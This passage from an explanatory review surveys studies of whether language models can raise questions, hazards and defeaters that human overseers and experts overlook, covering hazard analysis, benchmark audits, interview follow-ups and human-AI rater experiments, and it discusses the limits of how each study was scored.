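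The scoring has a more serious drawback for anyone interested in unasked questions, because it counts a question that matches nothing on the list as not useful, however good it is. The researchers reduced this problem by adding more labelled questions, after which the program missed about 5% of the useful ones instead of nearly 10%. But the guidelines also treat a question as invalid if it introduces a concept that is not in the passage. This rule keeps out irrelevant questions, but it would also exclude a question about contractors' platforms if the report under review never mentioned those platforms. Because the benchmark measures criticism of what somebody wrote, a high score is only weak evidence that a model can find what they left out.

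A model can also score well by asking the same type of question repeatedly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked what evidence supported a particular claim, and it did well because it chose good claims to ask about. Overseers may find such questions valuable, since people forget to ask for evidence. But a printed checklist could remind them to ask, so the model's contribution is choosing which claims to ask about.

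### Choosing among candidate questions

A public competition in 2025 used the same dataset. The winning team described its approach in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025). One model writes eight candidate questions and another picks the best three. Only half of the candidates come from instructions that include Walton's schemes, because mixing candidates written with and without the schemes worked better than using either kind alone. The team's three entries scored between 36% and 50% in the automatic scoring. Many of their questions matched nothing on the list, and after the organisers judged those by hand, the team's best entry reached 67.6%.

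In the team's own experiments with two small models from 2024, the first model wrote eight candidate questions and the second chose three. Of the chosen questions, 59% were useful, compared with 56% when the team picked three at random. Perfect selection using the labels would have reached 93.5%. The first model had therefore usually written at least three useful questions, but the second was only slightly better than chance at picking them.

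This suggests that a small model can supply good questions well before any model can rank them. If so, a list of eight is worth an overseer's time to read in full, and an assistant that shows only its top three may discard good questions. Reading a list of hundreds is impractical. The experiment did not test whether a person would choose better than the second model. If the circularity argument is right, people would choose badly on unfamiliar technical subjects, but the experiments on objectives suggest they would do well on matters they know.

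### Questions for the authors of a paper

Scientific peer review is closer to oversight than a debate is, because reviewers read a long technical document, question its authors and recommend whether to accept it. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to ask the kind of questions that good reviewers do. They took about 151,000 questions from public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and discarded those that were short, repetitive, vague or not about technical content, which left about 15,500.

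Experts then judged questions by people and models without knowing who or what had written them. Each question could earn one point on each of three criteria:

- Effort: answering it takes real thought, and a quotation from the paper would not be enough.
- Evidence: it relies on particular results, assumptions or arguments in the paper.
- Grounding: it concerns what this paper contains and could not apply to almost any paper.

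The researchers first trained a small model to imitate the reviewers' questions, but its questions matched only their tone and had no substance. They then used 572 of the experts' judgements to train a "reward model", a program that predicts how experts would score a question. It predicted 72% of the individual points correctly. GPT-5, without special training, predicted 53%, little better than flipping a coin. Finally, they trained IntelliAsk by having it write several questions about each paper, scoring them with the reward model, and making high-scoring kinds of question more likely. The table gives the average points that experts awarded in the final comparison.

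| Who or what wrote the question | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk (2026) | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Training raised the base model's score, as measured by the reward model, from 0.28 to 0.55. IntelliAsk still scored below o3, which had no special training for the task, and all the models scored far below people. The gap was widest on evidence, where people earned about three and a half times as many points as the best model.

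The comparison probably favoured the human reviewers in two ways. The papers came from the filtered collection, so the reviewers' questions were apparently among the one in ten that survived the filter. Each model also wrote only one question per paper, so a model that would have written a good question on its third try got no credit for it. Even so, the reviewers averaged only about half of the available points.

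Some of the questions an overseer most needs would also score poorly on these criteria. Whether a filter is switched on can be answered in one word, so the question would probably earn nothing for effort. A question about something the document never mentions would be unlikely to earn points for evidence or grounding. Training a model on expert judgements can therefore teach it to ask impressive questions about what is on the page, which is one danger of rewarding an assistant for questions that people find insightful.

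### Forecasters that look for their own mistakes

In *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, measured a related habit, whether a model looks for what it may have overlooked before it answers. The study covers 1,367 forecasting questions, such as whether the US Congress would pass a temporary budget by a certain date. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent read the reasoning behind each forecast and ranked ten habits associated with good human forecasters by how prominent they were. Three habits concern blind spots: imagining how the forecast could fail, considering how someone with other assumptions would read the evidence, and looking for events outside any trend. The table shows how often each habit ranked among the top three.

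| | Imagining failure | Other perspectives | Unusual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's best forecaster | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The last three models came out in early 2026. FutureSearch adds up each row and reports that its own forecaster focused on blind spots 61% of the time, compared with 15%, 9% and 7% for the others. These sums may be too high, because a forecast with two of these habits in its top three counts twice. FutureSearch's forecaster was also the most accurate, but the company says it can't tell whether these habits are the reason.

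The difference may also be easy to remove. FutureSearch's forecaster writes its reasoning under headings such as "Strongest Arguments for No", and any model would probably consider more objections if its instructions included such a heading. As with premortems in human teams, a section on possible failures won't necessarily include the right one. Looking for unusual events is the habit closest to finding unknown unknowns, and it was rarely prominent in any system's reasoning.

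### What people would have asked anyway

None of these studies tested whether the model's questions were new to people who had first written their own. A model could score 100% on the eggs problem by asking how many eggs Janet started with, which any adult would ask. A model that scored only 10% on a harder test might be more useful if that 10% consisted of questions no reviewer had thought of. The studies also did not measure uptake, because no overseer had to decide what to do with the questions.

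Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing whether models ask questions that reviewers miss, since they had questions from both about the same papers. But they compared the quality of the questions and not their content, so a model that repeated a reviewer's best point would have scored as well as one that raised an equally good point the reviewer had missed.

Researchers could add the missing step to several of these benchmarks with modest effort. For critical questions, they could ask a few readers to write their own objections to each passage, then give a model credit only for useful questions that none of the readers had written. They would also have to judge by hand any questions that don't match the existing list, as the competition's organisers did, because new questions are the least likely to be on it.

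The same step matters for omissions in clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that the experimenters had seeded with errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the other errors. The two methods that check facts one by one caught similar shares of omissions, though in different documents. If a doctor and an AI judge each catch a third of the omissions in the same notes, together they could catch anywhere from one third to two thirds, depending on how many they both catch.

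## Comparisons of questions raised by models and by experts

To measure how much a model's questions overlap with an expert's, researchers need a list from each for the same system. Safety engineering is a good place to look because engineers have written such lists for decades, using set procedures. Even there, few studies compare lists written independently. More often, experts read a model's list and mark the items they think are right, which measures the quality of the items but not whether the experts would have missed them.

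### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis methodically lists the ways a system could cause harm. Chemical engineers developed one method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in the 1960s. A team goes through a design one part at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what each part is meant to do. For a cooling pipe, "no flow" leads the team to ask what could stop the flow, what would happen next and what would protect people.

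STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a newer method from MIT, also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

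Both methods help the analyst see where to look next, much as category names helped people list more of their objectives. They are also laborious. With only 20 commands, STPA can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that might cause them, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

Early attempts to hand this work to language models, now mainly of historical interest, went badly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Diemert and Weber (2023) found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct, that Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found about half correct, and that Qi and colleagues concluded the results were unreliable unless people intervened.

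Raeisdanaei and colleagues (2024) had better results with GPT-4o. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and asked for 50 unsafe commands, such as braking during take-off, and 50 scenarios that could lead to harm. Reviewers who knew STPA labelled 39 of the unsafe commands correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They labelled 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful.

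The figure for scenarios is hard to accept as reported. The researchers had also given the model some hazards from other systems, including a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. In one, a communication error stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers labelled all 22 correct and useful, although a question about satellite data does not help an engineer check an aircraft's brakes. The braking example also came from a published handbook that the model may have seen in training.

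Product safety experts were more critical. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 list ways that products such as hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers could fail or injure someone. Thirteen professionals then assessed the results, most of them for two products each. In 19 of 24 assessments, they rated the list's completeness as good or better, and some were surprised by how much it covered. But the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a critical part that outside inspectors have to check regularly. One expert also complained that the text about hammers was so generic that it could have been about steak.

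ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, but its omission of the pressure vessel is still a useful warning that a long and varied list can look thorough while lacking an item any specialist would put near the top. The specialist noticed the omission because they already knew about pressure vessels. None of the experts wrote a list before reading ChatGPT's, and reading it first may have affected what they thought of.

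Collier and colleagues also gave the same instructions to three other systems. Each suggested some valid failures that the others had missed. This is some evidence that the models' misses were partly independent, which is when asking several models helps most.

Newer software prevents some omissions. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates four empty slots for each command, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model has to fill every slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one by accident. However, the model also lists the controllers and commands, and it has no slots to guide it there. If it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller, and the finished analysis still looks complete. The same would happen if a company left its contractors' platforms out of the diagram.

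Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyze itself and checked how many of 29 principles for safe use of such tools its analysis mentioned. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 26, and a weaker pair covered 15. The tool's instructions already contained the principles, so this mostly tested whether the models could apply a list. The result suggests that stronger models make better use of the same guidance, but not that they would outperform a safety engineer.

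### Doubts about a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A defeater is a doubt that, if sound, would undermine one of the case's claims. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes defeaters by whether they attack a claim, the evidence for it or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

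The drone flights in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) can serve as the basis for an example. The claim is that a small drone has enough power for an 8-minute flight, and the evidence is the battery use engineers measured on two 1-minute flights.

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false: strong wind could drain the battery faster than expected.
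- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence: the battery monitor may be out of calibration.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference: two short flights may not represent a long one, so even perfect measurements would not support the claim.

Each of these doubts converts easily into a question for the engineers, such as when somebody last calibrated the monitor.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with 123 that human analysts had already written for claims in two assurance cases. One case was for a drone's battery, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. The model received the claims one at a time, with no background on either system. It fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third and missed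 17.

GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One CERN claim was, in effect, that the system would not shut off the beam unless it lost a certain 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, because a similar one could give a false all-clear. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal. An overseer might well not question it either, so overseers most need help with questions of this kind.

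Gohar, Lutz and colleagues then kept asking the model for more defeaters for the drone battery, and judged five of the new ones reasonable. These included a missed waypoint that forces the pilot to turn back, a failing component that drains power, and repeated manoeuvres to dodge outside interference. The model's example of interference was an attack by birds, which is a common danger to drones.

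These five pass the first part of the three-part test because the human list existed before the model produced its own. They only just pass, because one member of the research team wrote the human list for the battery, and a second analyst might have thought of the birds. The researchers report that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about the budget, but not how many they rejected.

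### Follow-up questions in interviews

Before building software, analysts interview the people who will use it. Users often leave out needs that seem too obvious to mention, so the result depends on what the analyst thinks to ask.

For *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), Shen, Singhal and Breaux of Carnegie Mellon University recorded 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. They chose 20 of the interviewers' follow-up questions and had GPT-4o write a question for the same point in each conversation. Members of the public, who did not know whether an interviewer or GPT-4o had written each question, rated the questions for relevance, clarity and how informative the answer was likely to be. GPT-4o's questions scored about 0.2 points higher on each six-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

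The researchers then gave GPT-4o and a human analyst a list of 14 common interviewer mistakes, such as failing to ask about alternatives or letting an unstated assumption pass. For 128 cases in which both had found the same mistake in an interviewer's question, GPT-4o and the analyst each wrote a replacement that avoided it. Raters preferred GPT-4o's version in 87 of these cases. They also found its questions more relevant, clearer and more informative.

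This comparison is only weak evidence that guided models produce better questions than people do. The analyst had the same guidance as the model but was only one person, and wrote all the questions from transcripts. The raters had no training in interviewing, and fluent wording may have impressed them. The interviewees were never asked the new questions, so nobody knows whether their answers would have revealed anything.

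In the recordings, about 71% of the interviewers' follow-up questions depended on nothing earlier than the previous remark, and half needed no context at all. Shen and colleagues suspect that interviewers are too busy listening to connect remarks made far apart. A model could help here because it can compare an answer with everything said in the previous hour, although this experiment did not test whether this would improve its questions.

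*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could conduct a whole interview by chat. Students played the owner of a ski resort or a hair salon who wants new software. Each student first read a description of the business, from which the researchers had drawn up 12 requirements for the resort or 8 for the salon. With three-sentence instructions, GPT-4o fully elicited about 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13%. It did slightly worse with longer instructions based on interviewing guidelines.

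About 15% of the questions under the short instructions brought up something the student had not mentioned, such as a loyalty programme for customers. These questions come closest to what an overseer would want from an assistant, but Korn and colleagues noticed that they sometimes steered the interview. The comparison with people covered only interviewing mistakes, and the model made about as many as trained students had in an earlier experiment. The comparison does not show whether those students would have elicited more than 61% of the requirements.

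Guidance had a much larger effect in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which ran 101 simulated interviews about websites. A program played the user and revealed certain requirements only when the interviewer asked about them. The table shows the share of these requirements that the interviewer found, both overall and for visual style alone.

| Guidance for the interviewing model | All unstated requirements | Style only |
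|---|---|---|
| Ask questions freely | 13% | under 1% |
| Reason before each question | 8% | under 1% |
| The short instructions from *LLMREI* | 39% | 9% |
| Avoid common interviewer mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| Follow a tree of possible questions | 69% | 55% |

GPT-5.1, a far stronger model than GPT-4o, found only 13% of the requirements when it chatted freely, but 69% when it used the tree. The tree starts with broad areas such as content and style, divides them into functions such as search, and ends with details such as how to sort the results. Six other models using the tree found between 55% and 68%, so the tree mattered more than the choice of model.

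The tree had an advantage, though, because Jin and colleagues built it from descriptions of other websites in the same collection that supplied the test, and its broadest branches were the three categories the test used to sort requirements. It is in effect a checklist drawn from earlier cases. Giving an assistant such a checklist is sensible when earlier cases exist, but there are none for the first review of a new kind of AI system.

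### Defects that experts had missed

The clearest cases of models finding what experts had missed come from reviews of benchmarks. A task in a benchmark for AI agents has an instruction, a reference solution, a program that grades the agent's work, and a computer environment. If these parts don't fit together, a capable agent can fail because of a flaw in the task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which shows a model all four parts and takes it through a fixed series of checks.

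BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed in several rounds. The creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instruction named one file of heart recordings and the reference solution used a different one. In another, the agent was instructed to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule's structure, but the marking program looked for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would have failed.

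These findings do well on the three-part test. The experts had finished their reviews before the models began and had not listed these defects. The defects were relevant because some made tasks impossible, which distorted the scores people use to compare agents. The creators confirmed the defects, which is at least the start of uptake.

Each part of these tasks looks reasonable on its own. Tu and colleagues suspect that task writers do not notice what their instructions leave out because they already know what they meant.

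The researchers also tested the tool against experts' corrections to 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, together identified 20 of the 24 exactly. The models also reported inconsistencies that the experts had not, though Tu and colleagues call these only possible defects.

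Each list included defects that the other missed, so a benchmark's creators would do best to use both. The whole audit of 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15, so there is little reason not to. But these defects were contradictions between documents the reviewers already had, and a model with the same four documents could not have discovered that a fifth was missing.

### Why a valid new finding can count as an error

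Many of these studies treat the experts' list as an answer key, so a good item that matches nothing on the list counts as a mistake. The benchmark of critical questions has the same drawback.

Suppose experts list 20 hazards and a model lists 15, ten of which are also on the experts' list. Of the other five, three are real hazards that the experts overlooked and two are mistakes. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct. Scored against the experts' list, the model's precision is 10 out of 15, or 67%, but its true precision is 13 out of 15, or 87%. Only the three overlooked hazards could pass the three-part test, yet this scoring counts them as errors, just like the two mistakes. A model could score 100% by copying the experts' list, without raising any hazard they had missed.

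If developers train a model to raise such a score, the model learns to leave out whatever experts tend not to mention. Even a very capable model would then share the experts' blind spots.

This problem appeared when Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which hazards could lead to which losses in examples from the STPA handbook. For a radiation therapy machine, the handbook, written by leading experts on the method, lists 4 links among 16 possible pairs. GPT-4o made the same 4 and added 4 more, so its precision was 50%. The researchers reviewed the extra links in the handbook's examples and concluded that several were clearly right. For instance, the handbook had not linked the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment".

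Scoring can also make familiar items look new. Tetteh and colleagues found that an early version of their tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. Even after the researchers changed the tool to compare the words in each item, its match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. A study that relies on wording could therefore count many of a model's questions as original when the experts had asked them in other words.

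The remedy for both errors is to judge unmatched items by hand, as the organisers of the critical-questions competition did. Ideally, the judges would see the model's unmatched items mixed with the experts' and not know which were which. Otherwise they may be too strict with the model or, if they built it, too generous. Tu and colleagues did part of this by sending their findings to the creators of ScienceAgentBench. They did not do this for BIXBench, and they warn that the share of findings that match the experts' revisions measures agreement rather than true precision.

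### Picking out the important items

Tetteh and colleagues' tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system in tests across several systems and developers' models. An overseer who has time to review only ten of these commands needs a way to choose which ten.

Engineers often rank possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the three scores and start with the failures that have the highest results. The experts who liked ChatGPT 3.5's lists of failures thought much less of its scores. They rated its likelihood scores poor or fair in 16 of 23 assessments and its detection scores poor or fair in 15 of 23. One expert pointed out that a drainage fault that could flood a house had received only a 5 for severity. Because FMEA multiplies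 the scores, one bad estimate can move a serious failure far down the list. Current models may estimate these scores better, but their ability to list failures well is not evidence that they do.

People may not rank the items reliably either. Viger and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the protection system at CERN. Two reviewers, working with specialists, marked each defeater on what the flaw was, where it applied and why it mattered. They gave 0 for an absent or unusable answer, 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) reanalysed the marks in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*.

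Two reviewers used a three-point scale to rate the explanation of why the flaw mattered in each of the 75 cruise-control defeaters. One gave the top mark 55 times and the other 50 times, but they gave the same mark in only 42 cases, about as many as chance would produce. They agreed more, though still only moderately, on whether the defeater identified the right part of the argument. Agreement is hard to show when most marks are at the top of the scale, so the reviewers may have differed less than these figures suggest. The marks also measured how well GPT-4 had expressed each doubt, not how much the doubt mattered for safety, so even perfect agreement would not have shown an engineer which defeater to investigate first.

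Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make the marking more consistent by training software mainly on cases where the reviewers agreed. On the cases where they disagreed, the preferred version achieved an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1, but this score apparently counts agreement with either reviewer. Against one reviewer at a time, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top mark 169 times out of 184, which makes it nearly useless for ranking. The software's inputs included how closely a defeater's wording resembled the text of the assurance case. This is a risky guide to relevance, since a danger the case never mentions may resemble it least.

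Ranking matters less when each item is quick to check. BenchGuard cites the lines it flags as conflicting, so a person who knows the task can often confirm or dismiss a finding quickly and has little need to rank the findings by seriousness first. Ranking matters most when each answer takes weeks or costs a lot, and Wentworth's circularity argument is also strongest in those cases.

A user's early answers can help rank the remaining questions. In the simulated website interviews, GPT-5.1 found 41% of the unstated requirements when it had the question tree but no special method for choosing questions from it. That rose to 69% when the software put the branches closest to the user's request first, reordered them after each answer and dropped those the user had ruled out. For instance, if the user said the site needed no login, the software dropped any remaining questions about logins.

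An overseer could shorten a long list of hazards in the same way, by starting with the questions whose answers would make many others irrelevant. This works only if the early answers are right. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on its model's reasoning was negligible, and software that dropped every line of questioning somebody had ruled out would have dropped the questions about that pressure.

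## Studies of people working with an AI that raises questions

A list of hazards may widen a reader's search by mentioning dangers they had overlooked, or narrow it if they check only the items listed. Experiments offer some evidence for both effects, but most of them used tasks that only partly resemble a risk review.

### Assistants that look beyond the user's questions

Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, argue that people tend to settle on problems they already know how to solve. They liken this to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, people's habit of often ending a search once they find something good enough. They propose that people and language models look for problems together. The model scans more material than a person could and suggests possible problems, and the person decides which to pursue.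 The person and the model then refine the problem together, and the model plays the part of customers to test whether the problem is real.

Sabbah and Li illustrate the proposal with an invented start-up but don't test it. The last step looks the least promising for raising unasked questions, because a model that overlooked a problem may well simulate customers who never mention it. Sabbah and Li accept that simulated customers can't replace real ones.

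Co-STORM, a research tool that Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, uses a similar idea to help people explore an unfamiliar topic. The user watches several AI agents search the web and discuss the topic, and can join in at any time. Most of the agents play experts from different fields. After two turns in a row that only give answers or further details, a moderator agent asks a question that takes the discussion in a new direction.

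The moderator gets its ideas from search results that the experts have not used. Co-STORM scores each unused passage by how closely it resembles the topic and how little it resembles the question that led to it:

Score = √[similarity to the topic × (1 − similarity to the question)]

Suppose two passages both have a similarity of 0.64 to the topic. One has a similarity of 0.75 to the original question and scores 0.40. The other has a similarity of 0.19 to the question and scores 0.72, so the moderator is more likely to ask about it. An assistant for overseers could search a company's records in the same way, looking for documents about the system that have not answered any question so far.

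Jiang and colleagues tested the design with simulated users and had a language model grade the final reports. The average score for depth fell from 3.77 to 3.41 out of 5 without the moderator, but stayed at 3.77 with the moderator and only one expert. The moderator's questions about neglected material therefore seem to have mattered more than having several points of view.

Twenty volunteers then researched two topics each, one with Co-STORM and the other with either Google Search or a chatbot that could search the web. They rated Co-STORM higher for serendipity, meaning how much new and unexpected information they came across. Those who compared it with Google gave average ratings of 3.90 for Co-STORM and 2.70 for Google, and those who compared it with the chatbot gave 3.78 for Co-STORM and 2.78 for the chatbot. Overall, 70% preferred Co-STORM to Google and 78% preferred it to the chatbot.

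These ratings show that people liked the tool and felt they had discovered something. The volunteers had not written down what they planned to look up, so they may have found some of the surprises in their next search anyway. They also had no decision to make, so it is unclear whether any of the discoveries mattered.

### Liking a question and benefiting from it

People's preferences can also make a good question look bad. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) showed 50 participants real messages to chatbots, each with three possible replies. In one sample message, someone was considering a career change but was afraid of regretting it. The replies were a direct answer with general advice, an offer to give a straightforward answer, and a "curiosity-oriented" question about which parts of the current job would be hardest to give up.

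Participants usually preferred the direct answer and found it more natural. But when asked which reply would make them more curious or more likely to continue, they chose the curiosity-oriented question more often. Training an assistant only on which replies people prefer could therefore teach it to stop asking such questions. Borah and colleagues point to earlier research in which students favoured teaching that felt effective, even though they learned less from it.

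Most of the questions did not get clear support, even as prompts for thought. A participant was counted as favouring a question if it made them curious, seemed acceptable to ask, and did not feel annoying or unsafe. By this standard, participants clearly agreed that 18 of the 93 questions were useful and 39 were not, and they were divided on the other 36. They were more receptive to questions about advice, creative work and research plans than to questions that followed a request for an explanation. However, they were judging other people's messages, and might have valued a career question more if the career had been their own.

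The researchers also examined four collections of older conversations, in which only 17% to 28% of the assistants' questions were curiosity-oriented. In the three collections with chatbots, users' next messages showed curiosity roughly 10 to 14 percentage points more often after a curiosity-oriented question than after an ordinary one. This may reflect the users more than the questions, since inquisitive users are more likely to be asked curiosity-oriented questions. When the researchers followed a separate sample over five further messages, they found no clear difference at any point.

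### More varied discussion among people

Measuring what people say in a discussion avoids relying on their opinions of a tool. For *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads in November 2026. Three threads had only people, three also had ordinary AI agents, and three had people and agents playing characters based on Reddit users. An agent had a chance to reply after every two human comments.

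The researchers used software to score how similar in meaning the students' own posts were. A score of 1 would mean that all the posts had the same meaning, and lower scores mean more variety. The average score was 0.40 in the threads without AI, 0.30 with ordinary agents and 0.31 with agents playing characters. Students wrote about two comments each in all three conditions, so the extra variety didn't come from writing more.

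The variety probably did not come from the agents' own comments. When Chakraborty and colleagues had agents continue real Reddit discussions, the agents' comments were much more alike than people's. Average similarity was 0.54 for ordinary agents, 0.46 for agents playing characters, and 0.23 for people. The agents may have helped by replying to students whom others would have ignored. Without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% and 21% in the threads with agents. After one student wrote that the family dog had eaten the holiday meal, an agent asked whether enough was left to salvage dinner, and the student came back to finish the story.

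If this explanation is right, an assistant could help an overseer by drawing out what the overseer already knows, as a category name can. But the experiment is weak evidence for the explanation, because with only three threads in each condition, one unusual thread could account for much of the difference. More variety also doesn't guarantee relevance. Students in the threads with AI talked more about games, films and other holidays, and a risk review could likewise score well for variety by straying off topic.

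The students did not enjoy the more varied discussions noticeably more. Those with ordinary agents felt more "heard" (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 without AI), but most other ratings were similar. The Co-STORM trial found that people liked the tool but did not measure what they had missed. In this study, people said more varied things but did not feel much different. A trial of an assistant for overseers needs to measure both how people feel about using it and whether it helps them raise things they would have missed.

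### Useful questions that did not improve judgements

The experiment closest to an overseer's situation gave people AI-written questions and measured whether they reached better conclusions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 problems each. The problems covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. For each problem, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 (June 2023 version), which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the problem online. One group also received a prioritized list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

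Specialists reviewed the lists for the problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought each list had at least one question that was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet participants with the questions got 73% of the problems right, compared with 74% for those without. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

One possible reason is that the useful questions were hard to pick out, since often fewer than half of the six or so questions on a list were useful. Another is that participants would have asked many of them anyway. For example, one translation problem depended on the difference between two Lojban words, and the top two questions were what each word meant. Such questions are relevant to the decision but fail the first part of the three-part test.

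Participants may also have read what they found as support for GPT-4's answers because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The scores alone cannot show whether people ignored the best questions or pursued them and misread the results.

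Pay and instructions may have made a difference. The first 67 participants earned a fixed amount for each problem they completed, and those with the AI's questions did slightly worse than those without (72% compared with 74%). The other 39 also earned a bonus for correct answers, and among them, the scores with and without the questions were too close to tell apart. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so the bonus may not explain the different result. Still, people who have little to gain from a better answer may treat a list of questions as just another task to finish.

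This result gives some support to Wentworth's argument that people who can't think of the right question can't recognise it either. The support is limited because GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the questions, and current models may write better ones. The participants also had to judge unfamiliar technical subjects in 20 minutes, while an overseer usually has more time and can ask a specialist.

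Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the first sandwiching trial, in which people working with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The researchers suggest that some of the gain came from participants simply answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. This strategy doesn't require anyone to ask better questions, and it helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

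### Critiques, verdicts and evidence

An assistant can also point out a possible flaw directly. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI applied the same approach to code with a model named CriticGPT. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In both cases the models examined something already written, so these results are weak evidence about whether an assistant can help people find omissions.

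Google DeepMind has continued this work under the name "rater assistance", in which an AI assistant helps people judge the output of other AI systems. In *Scalable Oversight*, an early talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that an assistant can raise people's average score by helping them when it is right, yet make them do worse than they would have done alone when it is wrong. People can also trust it too little and ignore good advice.

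Jain and colleagues studied this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI checker searched the web for evidence and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The table compares several ways of combining the checker with human raters.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
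|---|---|
| People individually | 75.1% |
| Majority vote among people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 difficult sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people working without help 71.3%. The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance. When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

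As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of assistance that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. An organisation that adopts an assistant because of one successful trial should therefore repeat the trial once its reviewers are used to the work.

A question is more like the evidence in this experiment than the verdicts, because it directs people's attention without giving them a conclusion. But the freelancers' questions did this too, and they didn't help. The freelancers had already seen GPT-4's full answer, which may have influenced them more. An overseer checking a developer's claim might do better to see the assistant's questions and evidence before its opinion.

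### The competence shadow

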